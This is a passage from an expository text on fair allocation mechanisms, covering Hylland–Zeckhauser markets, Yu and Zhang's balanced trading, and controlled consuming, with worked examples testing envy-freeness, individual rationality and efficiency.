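Both equilibria violate EENE. With utilities 10, 4 and 0, agent 1 has only half a unit of a and b combined, while agent 3 has a whole unit. With utilities 10, 8 and 0, agent 1 has less of its favourite object than agent 2 has.

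No other choice of utilities would give an equilibrium free of envy. A market equilibrium with the cheapest-allotment rule is ordinally efficient, and in this economy only the probabilistic serial allocation is both ordinally efficient and free of envy. So agent 1 would have to buy half of a and a quarter each of b and c, while agent 2 bought half of a and half of c. Agent 2 would spend its whole income, because otherwise it would trade some c for more a. Agent 1 has the same income, so it could afford its allotment only if b cost no more than c, but at those prices it would buy b instead of c.

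Envy can also remain because of individual rationality. An agent whose income covers its endowment can buy an allotment with at least the same expected utility, but that allotment may not stochastically dominate the endowment. Yu and Zhang therefore let each agent buy only allotments that satisfy individual rationality, within a small error that they later shrink to zero. Whether an allotment dominates an endowment depends on the agent's ranking, so two agents with equal endowments but different rankings may be allowed to buy different allotments.

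In the four-owner economy, this restriction produces envy. Suppose each agent's utilities for the four objects, from its best to its worst, are 10, 8, 4 and 0, and the prices of o1, o2, o3 and o4 are 5, 4, 0 and 1. Each endowment is then worth 2.5.

| Agent | Buys | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | This is the best allotment it can afford. |
| 2 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | It must keep its half of o1, which takes all its income. |
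| 3 | 1/2 of o1, 1/2 of o3 | This is the best allotment it can afford. |
| 4 | 1/2 of o2, 1/2 of o4 | Every other allotment it may buy costs more. |

The market clears exactly, and the outcome is the exchange between agents 1 and 3 that violates equal-endowment no envy (EENE). Agent 2 values its own allotment at 5 and agent 1's at 6, so it envies agent 1 even in expected utility. It has enough money to buy agent 1's allotment but is not allowed to, because that allotment does not include o1.

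Without the restriction, agent 2 would spend its income at these prices on 3/8 of o1 and 5/8 of o4, which it values at 6.25. But it would then have less o1 than it started with, and with a strong enough preference for o1 it would be worse off than without trading.

### Why equal treatment of equals survives

Equal treatment of equals is easier to secure because it concerns only agents with the same endowment and the same ranking. Their equal endowments give them the same income, so if the designer also assigns them the same utilities, they may buy the same allotment. They may still buy different ones when several are equally good. Suppose two such agents have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for a, b and c, whose prices are 2, 1 and 0, and each agent has an income of 1. One might buy all of b while the other buys half of a and half of c. Both allotments cost 1 and have an expected utility of 5.

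Yu and Zhang solve this by giving each agent in such a group the average of the group's allotments. In the example, both agents receive 1/4 of a, 1/2 of b and 1/4 of c. The new allocation is still an equilibrium, for the following reasons:

- The average costs no more than the agents' common income, because each of the original allotments was affordable.
- It satisfies the individual rationality restriction, because its running totals are the averages of running totals that were all large enough.
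- Its expected utility equals that of each original allotment, so no agent can do better at these prices.
- The group buys the same total amount of each object as before, so the market still clears.

The allotments remain identical as Yu and Zhang shrink the permitted error in individual rationality to zero, so the limiting allocation satisfies equal treatment of equals and individual rationality. They use this construction to prove the weak core is nonempty.

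Averaging does not remove envy between agents with different rankings. If agents 1 and 2 in the four-owner economy averaged their allotments, each would get a quarter of every object, so agent 2 would have only a quarter of o1 instead of the half that individual rationality guarantees.

### The practical cost of using prices

Prices can reflect information that rankings leave out. In Hylland and Zeckhauser's example, all three agents gain because the market allocation reflects how much the third agent likes b. But agents have to supply that information, and Hylland and Zeckhauser acknowledge that most people are unfamiliar with utility functions and may not bother to report them accurately. An agent might, for instance, lump together everything below its three favourite positions. Hylland and Zeckhauser expect the resulting loss to be small because people who do not bother are probably almost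 indifferent. That is plausible for objects near the bottom of a list but less convincing near the top, where someone may care a lot about getting their first choice and still have no idea whether the second is worth 60 or 80 percent as much.

Finding the prices is also hard. Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, prove that computing an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as computing an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game. Hylland and Zeckhauser had believed that trial and error would always work. Garg and colleagues show that markets with endowments include Hylland and Zeckhauser's market as a special case, so computing an exact equilibrium in those markets is at least as hard.

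Approximate equilibria are easier to find. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the market. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, it gives every agent an expected utility within about 0.076 of the best that an income of 1 could buy. But agents may overspend by the same amount, so one equal owner may spend more than another could afford, and the equal-income argument no longer rules out all envy. Garg and colleagues instead let incomes differ slightly from the value of endowments but require equal incomes for equal owners, which prevents envy in expected utility. They give a fast algorithm for finding these equilibria in the case where each agent simply divides objects into those it likes and those it does not.

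A designer could avoid asking for utilities by making them up, as Yu and Zhang do in their proof. This is harmless when the aim is only to show that a suitable allocation exists, but it is hard to defend as a practical rule because the invented numbers affect what people get. In the three-agent economy, agent 3 loses a quarter of b when the assumed utility of everyone's second-best object changes from 4 to 8, even though nobody's ranking changes.

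## Computing an allocation with no envy between equal owners

Yu and Zhang's balanced trading procedure uses only endowments and rankings, not utilities. At each step, every agent asks for its favourite remaining object and gives up as much as it receives. The outcome is always individually rational and ordinally efficient. It also satisfies EENE if agents who own the same shares give up the same amounts throughout the procedure. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman had asked whether any method could combine these three properties.

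Yu and Zhang first called the procedure the fractional top trading cycle. The 2020 version of their paper on indifference, now titled *Efficient and fair trading mechanisms on the full preference domain*, used that name.

### Why trading in cycles goes wrong

The older name refers to top trading cycles, David Gale's procedure for Shapley and Scarf's housing market. Each agent points to its favourite house, and each house points to its owner. Following the arrows always leads to a cycle. The agents in a cycle take the houses they pointed to and leave, and the others point again among the remaining houses. Cycles cannot overlap because each agent points to one house and each house has one owner.

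When a house has several owners, it points to all of them, so cycles can overlap. Suppose there are two copies of b and one each of c and d.

| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | one copy of b | c, d, b |
| Eve | one copy of b | d, c, b |
| Finn | 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d | b, c, d |
| Gina | 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d | c, d, b |

Dan and Eve are equal owners, and both want to exchange b for something better. The arrows form four cycles:

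- Dan gets c from Finn, who gets b from Dan.
- Eve gets d from Finn, who gets b from Eve.
- Eve gets d from Gina, who gets c from Finn, who gets b from Eve.
- Gina keeps her own share of c.

Running all four cycles at the same speed violates EENE here. After each cycle has moved a quarter of a unit, Finn has no c left, so Dan's only cycle ends. Eve can still exchange another quarter of b for Finn's last quarter of d. Gina keeps the rest of her c and then the rest of her d. Eve ends up with 3/4 of d and 1/4 of b, while Dan has 1/4 of c and 3/4 of b. Both rank b last, so EENE requires that they get the same total amount of c and d, but Eve gets three times as much as Dan.

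Eve does better than Dan because she can trade with Finn both directly and through Gina. Dan can trade with him only directly, since Gina wants to keep her c. Running the cycles one at a time does not solve the problem, because the result depends on the order. If the three-way exchange comes first, followed by Eve's exchange with Finn, Eve gets all of d and Dan keeps his b. If Dan's exchange comes first, he gets half of c.

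### The equations of one step

Balanced trading does not look for cycles. It uses linear equations to work out how much everyone trades. Let rᵢ(o) be the share of object o that agent i has left at the start of a step. The unknowns are

- xᵢ, the amount that agent i receives of its favourite remaining object;
- x(o), the total amount of object o that agents receive in this step.

The designer chooses a parameter λᵢ(o) for each agent and object, which is the fraction of x(o) that agent i supplies. For each object, these fractions add up to one across the agents, and λᵢ(o) = 0 if agent i has none of o left. The amounts must satisfy

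x(o) = the sum of xᵢ over all agents i whose favourite is o,

xᵢ = the sum of λᵢ(o)·x(o) over all remaining objects o,

λᵢ(o)·x(o) ≤ rᵢ(o) for every agent i and object o.

The first equation says that the amount of each object supplied equals the amount received. The second makes trade balanced, since its right-hand side is everything agent i gives up. The inequality prevents agents from supplying more than they have, and Yu and Zhang also allow the designer to set lower limits. An agent can supply an object to itself, which means keeping it.

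Many amounts satisfy these conditions, including zero for everyone. The procedure uses the largest solution, in which every agent trades as much as possible. It then updates the endowments and removes any objects that have run out, and the agents name their new favourites. The procedure stops when nothing is left.

In the simplest version, everyone who still owns some of an object supplies an equal amount of it, so λᵢ(o) is one divided by the number of remaining owners. In the example with Dan and Eve, suppose Finn receives an amount s of b. Dan and Eve each supply s/2 of it, so each receives s/2 of a favourite object. Finn and Gina supply equal amounts of c and equal amounts of d, so Gina also receives s. The total demand for c is s/2 from Dan plus s from Gina, or 3s/2, so Finn and Gina each supply 3s/4. Each has half of c, so s can be at most 2/3.

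At s = 2/3, Dan gets 1/3 of c and Eve gets 1/3 of d. Since c has run out, Dan, Eve and Gina all want d next. By the same reasoning, Dan and Eve each get 1/6 of d in the second step, then keep the remaining half of their b. Dan ends up with 1/3 of c, 1/6 of d and 1/2 of b, and Eve with 1/2 of d and 1/2 of b, so each has half a unit of the two better objects combined.

### Why a largest solution always exists

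Yu and Zhang prove that a solution exists by linking the equations to Wassily Leontief's closed input-output model, in which industries use one another's products as inputs and nothing enters or leaves the system. Solving that model means finding output levels at which each industry makes exactly as much of its product as the industries together use. In balanced trading, the agents and objects take the place of industries.

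In both models, the coefficients of each unknown on the right-hand side of the equations add up to one. Each xᵢ appears there once, in the equation for agent i's favourite, and each x(o) appears with the coefficients λᵢ(o), which add up to one across agents. Adding all the equations therefore gives the same sum on both sides, whatever the amounts. This makes one equation redundant, so there are fewer independent equations than unknowns, and there must be a solution other than zero.

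That solution might contain negative amounts, but dropping the minus signs gives another solution. Without the signs, each left-hand side is at most as large as its right-hand side, because positive and negative terms no longer cancel. The left-hand sides still have the same total as the right-hand sides, so every equation must hold exactly. Multiplying these nonnegative amounts by a small enough positive number brings them within the limits.

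A similar argument shows that there is a largest solution, in which every amount is at least as large as in any other solution. Given any two solutions within the limits, we can take the larger of the two amounts for each agent and each object. Each left-hand side is again at most as large as its right-hand side, and the totals are equal, so the combined amounts also form a solution. They stay within the limits because each x(o) comes from one of the original solutions.

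The largest solution must reach at least one limit, since otherwise everyone could trade a little more. So at each step, some agent runs out of some object, and an economy with n agents and n objects needs at most n² steps.

Some agents may receive nothing in a step, as in the earlier example where P and Q each own half of b. P ranks the objects a, c, b, and Q ranks them c, b, a. Agent R owns all of a and wants to keep it. S owns half of c and wants b, and T owns the other half of c and wants to keep it.

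If co-owners supply equal amounts, the equations for the first step include

x_R = x(a) and x(a) = x_R + x_P.

So P receives nothing. P supplies half of the b that agents receive, so x(b) must be zero too, and S gets nothing. S supplies half of any c that agents receive, so x(c) is also zero, and Q and T get nothing. Only R trades, by keeping a. In the next step P also asks for c, and P and Q each exchange a quarter of b for it. Q cannot trade before P does because the equations require the two to supply b in equal amounts.

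### Why the outcome is individually rational and efficient

Suppose the last of agent i's k best objects has just run out. Until then, agent i's favourite available object was always one of those k, so it has received nothing else. It has also given up all its shares of those k objects, and perhaps shares of others. Since it received as much as it gave up, it now has at least as much of its k best objects as it owned at the start. This is true for every k, so the outcome is individually rational.

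If the outcome were not ordinally efficient, some agents could gain by trading objects in a cycle, each giving up an object for one it prefers. In balanced trading, an agent receives an object only after every object it prefers has run out. So each agent in the cycle would get an object that ran out before the one it gave up. Following the cycle all the way around, each object would have to run out before itself, which is impossible.

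These arguments do not depend on how the designer chooses λᵢ(o). The parameters affect only how the gains from trade are divided, so the designer can use them to make the outcome fair without losing efficiency or discouraging anyone from taking part.

### The four-owner economy, step by step

In the four-owner economy, agents 1 and 2 each own half of o1 and half of o3, and agents 3 and 4 each own half of o2 and half of o4. In the first step, agent 1 wants o2 and the others want o1. With equal amounts from co-owners, the equations are

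x(o1) = x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and x(o2) = x₁,

x₁ = x₂ = x(o1)/2 and x₃ = x₄ = x(o2)/2.

Nobody wants o3 or o4 yet, so x(o3) and x(o4) are zero. If agent 1 receives s, then agent 2 also receives s, and agents 3 and 4 receive s/2 each. Agents 1 and 2 each have half a unit of o1 and supply s of it, so s = 1/2.

| Step | Favourites of agents 1, 2, 3, 4 | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Agent 4 gets | Runs out |
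|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o2, o1, o1, o1 | 1/2 of o2 | 1/2 of o1 | 1/4 of o1 | 1/4 of o1 | o1 |
| 2 | o2, o2, o2, o2 | nothing | nothing | 1/4 of o2 | 1/4 of o2 | o2 |
| 3 | o4, o4, o3, o4 | 1/4 of o4 | 1/4 of o4 | 1/2 of o3 | 1/2 of o4 | o4 |
| 4 | o3, o3 (agents 1 and 2 only) | 1/4 of o3 | 1/4 of o3 | finished | finished | o3 |

In step 2, agents 1 and 2 have only o3 to offer, which nobody wants yet, so agents 3 and 4 keep their remaining o2. In step 3, agent 3 wants o3 and takes half a unit of it, a quarter each from agents 1 and 2. In return, those two get a quarter of o4 each. The final allocation is

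| Agent | o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

ETE holds because no two agents have both the same endowment and the same ranking. The next table tests EENE by comparing each agent's running totals with those of its equal owner, using that agent's own ranking.

| Ranking used | Own totals for 1, 2 and 3 best | Equal owner's totals |
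|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: o2, o1, o4, o3 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 3/4 |
| Agent 2: o1, o2, o4, o3 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 0, 1/2, 3/4 |
| Agent 3: o1, o2, o3, o4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Agent 4: o1, o2, o4, o3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 |

No agent's total is smaller than its equal owner's, so EENE holds. But Yu and Zhang show that agents 1 and 3 would both be better off leaving this allocation and trading with each other.

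No other allocation in this economy is individually rational, ordinally efficient and free of envy between equal owners. Individual rationality gives agent 2 half of o1 and agent 4 half of o4, and everyone gets half a unit from each pair. EENE requires agents 3 and 4 to get equal shares of o1, and agents 1 and 2 to get equal shares of o4. If agent 1 held any o1, it could trade it with agent 3 or 4 for o2, and both would gain. So agents 3 and 4 must split the remaining half of o1 equally. Similarly, if agent 3 held any o4, it could trade it with agent 1 or 2 for o3, so agents 1 and 2 must split the remaining half of o4 equally.

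### Why equal owners do not envy each other

The general condition for EENE concerns agents who have the same shares left at the start of a step. If i and j are two such agents, they must supply equal amounts of every object in that step:

if rᵢ(o) = rⱼ(o) for every o, then λᵢ(o) = λⱼ(o) for every o.

Yu and Zhang prove that this is enough to guarantee EENE. Suppose agents i and j start with the same endowment. In the first step they give up the same amount of every object, so they have the same shares left. The same is then true in every later step. Since each agent receives as much as it gives up, i and j also receive the same total amount in every step, though perhaps of different objects.

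The rest of the proof follows the one for probabilistic serial. When the last of agent i's k best objects runs out, everything i has received comes from those objects. Agent j has received the same total, perhaps partly in other objects, and neither can get more of the k objects later. So Tᵢ(pᵢ, k) ≥ Tᵢ(pⱼ, k) for every k, which means i does not envy j. Swapping the two agents in the argument shows that j does not envy i.

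This condition holds if co-owners supply equal amounts, because each agent's λᵢ(o) then depends only on whether it still owns some of o. It also holds if they supply amounts in proportion to their remaining shares. Both versions also limit envy between owners of unequal shares.

A weaker version of the condition would apply only to agents who have the same shares left and the same current favourite. This is enough for equal treatment of equals, because agents with the same endowment and ranking start with the same favourite, receive the same amount of it, and have the same shares left. The same happens at every later step, so their allotments are identical. But the weaker condition lets the designer treat two equal owners differently once their favourites differ.

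For example, Dan wants c in the first step and Eve wants d, so the designer could have Eve supply all of the b and Dan none. If Finn and Gina still supply equal amounts of c and d, Eve exchanges her whole copy of b for d. Finn gets Eve's copy of b, Gina gets all of c, and Dan keeps his own b. This allocation is individually rational and ordinally efficient, and satisfies ETE because no two agents with the same endowment have the same ranking. Yet Dan gains nothing from trade, while Eve, who has the same endowment, gets her favourite object.

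In the four-owner economy, the weaker condition gives the same result as the stronger one. The first two steps leave agents 1 and 2 with equal shares of o3, and both want o4 next, so the weaker condition also requires them to supply equal amounts. But a designer usually has to choose a rule before seeing the agents' rankings, and only the stronger condition guarantees EENE for all possible rankings.

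### Top trading cycles and probabilistic serial as special cases

In the housing market, every object has one owner, so each λᵢ(o) is either 0 or 1 and the designer has nothing to choose. When agents form a cycle, each wanting the next agent's house, they receive only houses from the cycle. Trade is balanced, so together they must receive everything they supply, and an outsider who wants one of those houses gets nothing in this step. The agents in the cycle exchange whole houses, as in top trading cycles, and the outsider has to choose again.

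In house allocation with equal splits, every agent owns 1/n of each object. The condition for EENE then requires all agents to supply equal amounts, so they all receive the same amount in every step. This amounts to eating at equal speed, so balanced trading becomes probabilistic serial. In the three-agent economy used to introduce that rule, agents 1 and 2 first want a and agent 3 wants b. Each agent supplies a third of the a that agents 1 and 2 receive, and a runs out when everyone has received half a unit, just as it runs out at time 1/2 under probabilistic serial.

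If the designer does not treat equal owners alike, balanced trading in house allocation still gives the same result as some eating procedure, but agents may eat at different speeds. Bogomolnaia and Moulin introduced this wider family of procedures and called them simultaneous eating algorithms.

### When agents are indifferent between objects

So far agents have ranked all objects strictly. When agents have ties, breaking them before trading starts can prevent trades that would help one agent without hurting another. In Yu and Zhang's example, agents i and j each own half of a and half of b. Agent i is indifferent between the two objects, and agent j prefers a. If the designer breaks i's tie in favour of a, both agents ask for a first, and each keeps its endowment. Giving all of a to j and all of b to i would make j better off and leave i just as happy.

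Breaking the tie in favour of b would work here but would cause the same problem if j preferred b. Any tie-breaking rule that does not depend on the other agents' preferences can therefore fail in this way.

Yu and Zhang instead let agents trade objects they have already received. If an agent holds an object that has run out, and another object it likes equally well is still available, the agent relabels what it holds as tradable. The agent then gets the same amount of an equally good object in return for whatever it gives up.

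In the example, suppose i and j first keep their halves of a. Object a has then run out, but b is still available, so agent i relabels its half of a. Agent i now asks for b and agent j for a. If both supply equal amounts of b, the equations for this step are

x(a) = xⱼ and x(b) = xᵢ,

xᵢ = x(a) + x(b)/2 and xⱼ = x(b)/2.

In the largest solution, i gives up its half of a and its half of b and receives a whole unit of b, while j receives half a unit of a. So i ends up with all of b and j with all of a, which is the only individually rational and efficient allocation.

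Relabelling can set off a chain. Suppose some of object h is still available. An agent who holds g likes g and h equally, so it relabels g. Another agent who holds f likes f and g equally, so it can now relabel f. A third agent who prefers f to everything else available can then get it, even though nobody who holds f has any interest in h. Missing such a chain could leave gains from trade unused, so each step begins with a search for all of them:

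1. **Labelling.** Agents relabel holdings that they like as much as some object still left in the endowments. Others then relabel holdings that they like as much as something already relabelled, and so on until nobody has anything to add.
2. **Pointing.** Each agent points to its favourites among everything available. If some of them are still left in the endowments, it points only to those. Otherwise it points to the favourites that became available in the earliest round of labelling.
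3. **Trading.** The agents trade the largest amounts that satisfy the equations. Additional parameters determine how an agent divides its demand when it points to several objects.

Another example from Yu and Zhang differs from the earlier three-agent economy only in agent 3's preferences. Each agent owns a third of each object. Agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, and agent 2 ranks them a, c, b. Agent 3 is indifferent between a and b and prefers both to c.

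| Step | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets | Agent 3 gives back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/5 of a | 2/5 of a | 1/5 of a, 1/5 of b | nothing |
| 2 | 1/10 of a | 1/10 of a | 3/10 of b | 1/5 of a |
| 3 | 1/4 of b | 1/4 of c | 1/4 of b | nothing |
| 4 | 1/4 of c | 1/4 of c | 1/4 of c | nothing |

In step 2, agent 3 receives three times as much as the others, but two thirds of that replaces the amount of a it gives back, so its net gain is 1/10, the same as theirs. Yu and Zhang sum up the rule for equal splits as "you request my house - I get your rate", meaning that an agent eats faster by exactly the rate at which others take its relabelled holdings. The final allotments are the same as under probabilistic serial when agent 3 strictly prefers b.

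The proof of EENE still works if we count net amounts, because exchanging one object for an equally good one does not affect an agent's welfare. Equal owners who give up equal amounts of their remaining endowments make equal net gains in every step. The proof also requires that an unavailable object never becomes available again, since otherwise agent j might later get more of agent i's best objects. Yu and Zhang prove that it never does. Individual rationality and ordinal efficiency also still hold.

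The strict form of ETE requires identical allotments. To satisfy it, the designer must also make agents with the same endowment and the same ranking divide their demand among tied objects in the same way and give up equal amounts of the holdings they relabel.

Ties are most common when each agent accepts some objects and rejects the others. For this case, Bogomolnaia and Moulin proposed the egalitarian solution, which gives out as many acceptable objects as possible and divides them as equally as it can. It first finds the group of agents with the fewest acceptable objects per member and shares those objects equally within the group. It then removes the group and its objects and repeats these steps with the remaining agents. Yu and Zhang prove that, with equal splits, balanced trading gives every agent the same amount of acceptable objects as the egalitarian solution.

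For example, suppose five agents have equal claims and only two objects, a and b, are acceptable to anyone. Three of the agents accept only a, the fourth accepts both, and the fifth accepts only b. The first three have one acceptable object among them, so each gets a 1/3 share of a, and the other two each get a 1/2 share of b. Random priority gives each of the first three only a 3/10 chance of an acceptable object, and each of the other two an 11/20 chance. The first three do worse under random priority because the fourth agent sometimes takes a when the fifth has already taken b.

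Katta and Sethuraman had already extended probabilistic serial to rankings with ties, and their extension also produces the egalitarian solution in this case. Their method solves a series of network-flow problems, whereas balanced trading needs only linear equations and also applies to unequal endowments.

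## Answering complaints from agents with different endowments

EENE allows any amount of envy between agents whose endowments differ even slightly. Ruling out all envy would go too far, because an agent who owns all of a popular house is entitled to keep it. No justified envy, which Yılmaz introduced for owners of whole houses, lies between EENE and a ban on all envy.

Suppose agent i envies agent j. The obvious remedy is for them to swap allotments. The envy is justified if j's new allotment would still dominate j's endowment, and unjustified if it would not. An allocation therefore satisfies no justified envy if, for every pair of agents,

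whenever pᵢ ≽ᵢ pⱼ fails, pᵢ ≽ⱼ ωⱼ also fails.

The second comparison uses agent j's ranking and endowment. Agent i's endowment plays no part in the test.

### Yılmaz's two examples

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman explain the distinction with two of Yılmaz's examples. The endowments are the same in both, but agents 1 and 2 have different rankings.

| Agent | Owns | Ranking in the first economy | Ranking in the second economy |
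|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| 2 | a | b, a, c | b, c, a |
| 3 | c | b, a, c | b, a, c |

In the first economy, agents 1 and 2 rank c last and own none of it, so individual rationality requires that they receive none. They share a and b, and ordinal efficiency requires that they swap houses. Agent 3 keeps c and envies both of them. Its envy is unjustified because agents 1 and 2 would each be worse off with c than with their original houses.

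In the second economy, agents 1 and 2 rank their own houses last, so any allotment is individually rational for them. If they swap houses and leave agent 3 with c, agent 3's envy is justified. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman give an alternative in which agent 1 gets half of a and half of c, agent 2 gets half of b and half of c, and agent 3 gets half of a and half of b. This allocation is individually rational and ordinally efficient, and no agent envies another.

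One might object that agents 1 and 2 can swap houses without agent 3's help, so agent 3 has no claim on the gains. Top trading cycles and balanced trading both produce that swap, so both can violate no justified envy. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman assume that agents have a right to use their endowments but not to trade them, as with a right to enter a lottery for a local public school. Agents 1 and 2 are then entitled only to something at least as good as what they have. If they own their houses outright, the objection is much harder to answer.

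### Why equals receive equal treatment

When rankings are strict, individual rationality and no justified envy together imply equal treatment of equals (ETE) for any two agents with the same endowment and the same ranking.

1. Individual rationality gives pᵢ ≽ᵢ ωᵢ. Since j has the same endowment and ranking, pᵢ ≽ⱼ ωⱼ as well.
2. Any envy that i felt towards j would therefore be justified, so no justified envy requires pᵢ ≽ᵢ pⱼ.
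3. The same argument with the agents exchanged gives pⱼ ≽ⱼ pᵢ.
4. The two agents share a ranking, so all their running totals are equal, and with no ties this means that pᵢ = pⱼ.

The first step fails if the rankings differ. An allotment that dominates the shared endowment under i's ranking may not dominate it under j's. In that case, i's envy of j is unjustified even though the two own the same things.

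This happens in the economy used earlier to compare random priority with probabilistic serial, where each of three agents owns a third of a, b and c. Under random priority, agent 1 envies agent 3, who ranks b first. Agent 1's allotment contains only a sixth of b, less than the third that agent 3 owns, so agent 3 would not find it acceptable and the envy is unjustified. But agent 1 also owns a third of b. If the three agents owned nothing at the start, agent 3 would find any allotment acceptable, and the same envy would be justified. Whether the envy is justified therefore depends on whether the designer describes common ownership as equal shares or as no initial ownership.

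The test also does not account for how much more the envied agent owns. Suppose i and j both rank h first, i owns none of it, and j owns 1 percent. If j receives all of h and i receives none, i's envy is unjustified, because i's allotment contains less of h than j started with.

### Controlled consuming

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman designed controlled consuming to satisfy individual rationality, ordinal efficiency and no justified envy. As in probabilistic serial, agents eat their favourite objects at equal speed, but controlled consuming continuously checks that everyone can still get an individually rational allotment.

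For that check, the procedure treats an endowment as a list of guarantees. An agent who owns a share of its k-th best object is guaranteed a share of the same size, which can come from any of its k best objects. For example, an agent who ranks the objects b, a, c and owns 0.99 of a is guaranteed a share of 0.99, which can come from b or a.

A network shows whether the available objects can satisfy all the guarantees at once. It works like a system of pipes:

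- A source has one pipe to each guarantee, with a capacity equal to the size of the guarantee.
- Each guarantee has pipes of unlimited capacity to all the objects that can satisfy it.
- Each object has a pipe of capacity 1 to a common drain.

With n agents, the guarantees add up to n. If n units can flow from the source to the drain, the flow satisfies every guarantee and describes an individually rational allocation. Such a flow exists at the start, since everyone can keep their own shares.

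A clock then runs from 0 to 1, and the procedure updates the guarantees as follows:

1. **Eating.** Each agent eats its favourite object among those still open to it. Its guarantee for that object grows at the speed of the clock, and its next guarantee further down the ranking shrinks at the same speed. An agent that already has a guarantee for its favourite object uses that up first.
2. **Stopping.** The clock pauses when a shrinking guarantee reaches zero, or when the maximum flow is about to fall below n.
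3. **Closing.** If the flow is about to fall, some set of objects has become a bottleneck, meaning that guarantees which only those objects can satisfy take up their whole supply. The procedure closes an agent's current object to it if the agent would otherwise take a growing amount from the bottleneck. The agent moves on to its next best object.

An object can become unavailable to one agent while another keeps eating it. An agent may keep eating an object if each new share only replaces a guarantee that the bottleneck already had to satisfy.

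Athanassoglou and Sethuraman illustrate the procedure with three agents.

| Agent | Ranking | Owns of a, b, c | Receives of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b | 0, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.505, 0, 0.495 |
| 2 | b, a, c | 0.99, 0, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.5, 0.01 |
| 3 | b, a, c | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.005, 0.5, 0.495 |

The clock pauses at six times.

| Clock | Agent 1 eats | Agent 2 eats | Agent 3 eats | Event at the end |
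|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | a | b | b | Agent 1's guarantee for c reaches zero |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | a | b | b | Agent 3's guarantee for a reaches zero |
| 0.02 to 0.5 | a | b | b | b runs out |
| 0.5 to 0.505 | a | a | a | a closes to agents 1 and 3 |
| 0.505 to 0.99 | c | a | c | a runs out |
| 0.99 to 1 | c | c | c | The procedure ends |

The pauses at 0.01 and 0.02 do not change what anyone eats. By time 0.01, agent 1 has eaten 0.01 of a, which satisfies its guarantee of 0.01 from a and c combined. From then on, it gives up its guarantee for b, its worst object. Agent 3 eats the share of b that it already owns until time 0.01, and from then until time 0.02 it gives up its guarantee for a.

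At time 0.5, agents 2 and 3 have finished b and turn to a, which agent 1 is already eating. Agent 2 owned 0.99 of a, so it must end up with at least 0.99 of a and b combined. It has 0.5 of b, so the procedure must reserve 0.49 of a for it, which leaves 0.51 for the other two. Agent 1 has already eaten 0.5 of that, and agents 1 and 3 divide the last 0.01 equally. At time 0.505, agents 1 and 3 must stop eating a, although 0.485 of it remains. Agent 2 eats the remainder by time 0.99 and then takes 0.01 of c.

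Agent 3 envies agent 2. They have the same ranking, but agent 2 has 0.99 of a and b combined, while agent 3 has 0.505. The envy is unjustified because a swap would leave agent 2 with far less than the 0.99 it started with.

Agents 2 and 3 receive equal amounts of b, even though agent 2 owns nearly all of a, which agent 1 wants, and agent 3 owns mostly c. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman stress that owning what agent 1 wants gives agent 2 no special advantage. An endowment matters in this procedure because of what it guarantees its owner. However, agent 1 can change the outcome by misreporting its ranking.

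### Why controlled consuming leaves no justified envy

The argument in the example works in general. Suppose the last of agent i's k best objects closes to agent i at time t. All k objects belong to a bottleneck set Y, and agent i ends up with exactly t units from Y.

If i envies j at this point in the ranking, j must end up with more than t units from Y. After time t, agents can take more from Y only to satisfy guarantees that already depended on it. So for some m, j's m best objects all belong to Y, and j's endowment contained more than t units of them. Agent i's allotment contains only t units from Y. It would therefore give j less of those m objects than j started with, so i's envy is unjustified.

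Individual rationality holds because the procedure replaces a guarantee only with a better one. Ordinal efficiency holds because Bogomolnaia and Moulin's simultaneous eating algorithms can produce the same outcome.

Yılmaz's original procedure for whole houses is simpler. As Yu and Zhang describe it, when individual rationality is about to fail for a group of agents, the procedure separates the group, along with the remaining houses they find acceptable, and solves that smaller problem. With fractional endowments, an agent can have up to n different guarantees, and the procedure cannot handle them separately. Controlled consuming therefore needs a larger network, but it is still practical to compute. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman show that the number of maximum-flow calculations it requires grows at most in proportion to n³, and they expect a careful implementation to be much faster.

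### The conflict with EENE

In the four-owner economy, controlled consuming and balanced trading give the same allocation, which satisfies both EENE and no justified envy. But Athanassoglou and Sethuraman prove that with five or more agents, no rule can always satisfy both criteria along with individual rationality and ordinal efficiency. Their proof uses the following economy, where each agent's ranking omits the objects that individual rationality prevents that agent from receiving.

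| Agent | Endowment | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 of b, 1/2 of e | a, d, b, e |
| 2 | d | a, e, d |
| 3 | 1/2 of b, 1/2 of e | a, b, e |
| 4 | c | b, c |
| 5 | a | c, a |

Individual rationality, ordinal efficiency and EENE leave only one possible allocation:

1. Suppose agent 1 or agent 3 received some b. Agent 4 would then lack some b and hold some c, so agent 5 would lack some c and hold some a. The three could trade b, c and a in a cycle, and all would gain. Ordinal efficiency therefore gives all of b to agent 4 and all of c to agent 5.
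2. Agent 3 owned half of b, so it must receive at least half a unit of a and b combined. With no b available, it needs at least half of a.
3. Agents 1 and 3 have equal endowments and both rank a first, so EENE gives them equal shares of it. Each gets half, and agent 2 gets none.
4. Agent 3 fills the rest of its allotment with half of e. The other half of e and all of d remain for agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 prefers d and agent 2 prefers e, so efficiency gives agent 1 half of d, and agent 2 gets the other half of d and the remaining half of e.

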